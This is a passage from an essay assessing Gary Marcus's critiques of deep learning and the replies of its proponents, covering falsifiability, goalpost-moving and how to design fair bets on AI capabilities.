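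Marcus has also defined hybrids in a way that makes his view very hard to refute. He told Browning and LeCun that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". By that definition, he can treat a network's failure at algebra as evidence that AI needs symbols, and still say that a network that learns algebra has become a hybrid. Lampinen's position has a similar weakness, because a connectionist can describe any use of a tool as a student picking up a pencil. Lampinen also admits that the original connectionists might not endorse his views.

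Marcus deserves credit for insisting that symbolic tools would stay important when Hinton was ridiculing the idea, and so do the connectionists for expecting networks to learn to use those tools.

### A wall that both sides can cite

Marcus's best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), came out a month before DALL-E 2. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded with a picture that DALL-E 2 had made from the title. People still quote the title whenever a new model does something impressive. If it means that deep learning was about to stop improving, it was plainly wrong.

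The text is much more cautious. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He listed truthfulness, reasoning and common sense among the areas where larger models had started to falter, and recommended hybrid systems. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That claim still holds, but almost no progress short of AGI could have disproved it.

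In early 2025, Marcus wrote that he had been agnostic in 2022 about how many more leaps there would be. He considered the one leap since then, GPT-4, "broadly consistent" with his warnings, but three leaps would have been consistent with them too. He had also used the wall metaphor earlier, writing in the 2018 paper that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". GPT-2 and GPT-3 both came out between the 2018 and 2022 warnings.

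The 2022 essay opens with a prediction that was far easier to check. In 2016, Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Marcus replied that not one radiologist had lost their job to it. That is evidence about employment, not about who reads scans better, but Hinton had invited the reply by adding that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton's forecast looks worse than Marcus's largely because Hinton set a deadline.

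Marcus could have made his own claim just as easy to check, for instance by predicting that no model trained only to predict text would score above 80% on a named reasoning test by 2026. That prediction could have turned out wrong, but it would have meant much more if it had turned out right.

### Moving the goalposts

Browning and LeCun accused deep learning's critics of naming a new limit every time researchers got past the old one. In the 1960s, critics said that neural networks couldn't handle non-linear functions. Later they said that the networks were too hard to train, then that there wasn't enough data or computing power, and after 2012 that they needed too many hand-labelled examples. By 2022 the complaint was about symbolic reasoning. Browning and LeCun thought researchers would get past that too.

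Marcus called that a weak argument, since the value of technology start-ups had also kept rising until it fell. He added that his own complaints about compositionality and unfamiliar situations hadn't changed since his 2001 book. This is a good answer, because the list of walls covers 60 years and many critics, and a field can get a new objection every decade without any one critic changing position.

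Supporters of deep learning have changed their position too. In 2015, LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for new paradigms to replace rule-based symbol manipulation. In 2022, Browning and LeCun wrote that everyone in deep learning agreed that human-like AI needed symbol manipulation. Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor, asked whether everyone in the field had agreed on this a decade earlier.

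There can be good reasons to drop a test that machines have passed. Marcus gives the example of the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. Chatbots could do well by acting paranoid or uncooperative, which showed a flaw in the test more than any ability in the chatbots. But a critic can claim that a test was flawed whenever a machine passes it.

The best way to tell an honest revision from an evasion is to check whether the critic said in advance what passing would mean. Chollet did this for ARC before o3's result, and afterwards he conceded that the result was a breakthrough.

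A critic should also be able to name the flaw that let the machine pass, specifically enough that others can check it. For example, a critic who thinks a model memorized the answers should expect it to fail on new questions of the same kind. If it passes those too, the objection has failed. Saying only that the model still doesn't *really* understand gives others no way to check.

Marcus's record on mathematics is mixed by this standard. In July 2025, he and Davis wrote that AI had autonomously proved just one theorem of even middling importance, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. They also asked whether the Olympiad systems' abilities would carry over to other fields. So when Marcus raised human guidance and transfer again after the Riemann proof, he was using standards he had already stated. But in the same essay, he and Davis dismissed Schmidt's forecast of world-class AI mathematicians within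 a year. By the following summer, Lampinen reports, a general-purpose language model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. To revise his position honestly, Marcus has to count that dismissal as a loss, as Litt did with his own bet on mathematics.

### What makes a good challenge

The cases suggest several ways to avoid these arguments:

- Agree on the terms and the judge before anyone knows the result, and then leave the terms alone. Alexander changed his prompts without asking Vitor, and had to apologize.
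- Keep the questions secret, or have a neutral person write them at the last moment. Alexander's five prompts were public for three years, which let Marcus blame contamination.
- Set a required success rate and use enough questions to measure it. With one try at each of 100 prompts and a pass mark of 85, a system that is right 90% of the time passes with probability 96%, and one that is right 80% of the time with probability 13%. If the test is to get five prompts out of five, those figures are 59% and 33%.
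- Say how much money, human help and outside software the system may use. The terms of Litt's bet did this, so it is clear that the Riemann proof would not have won it.
- Give people the same test. Hardly any human programmer could reliably pass Marcus and Brundage's coding task.
- Write down what each side will conclude from a pass and from a failure. Alexander and Vitor never did this, so they drew different lessons from the same five pictures.
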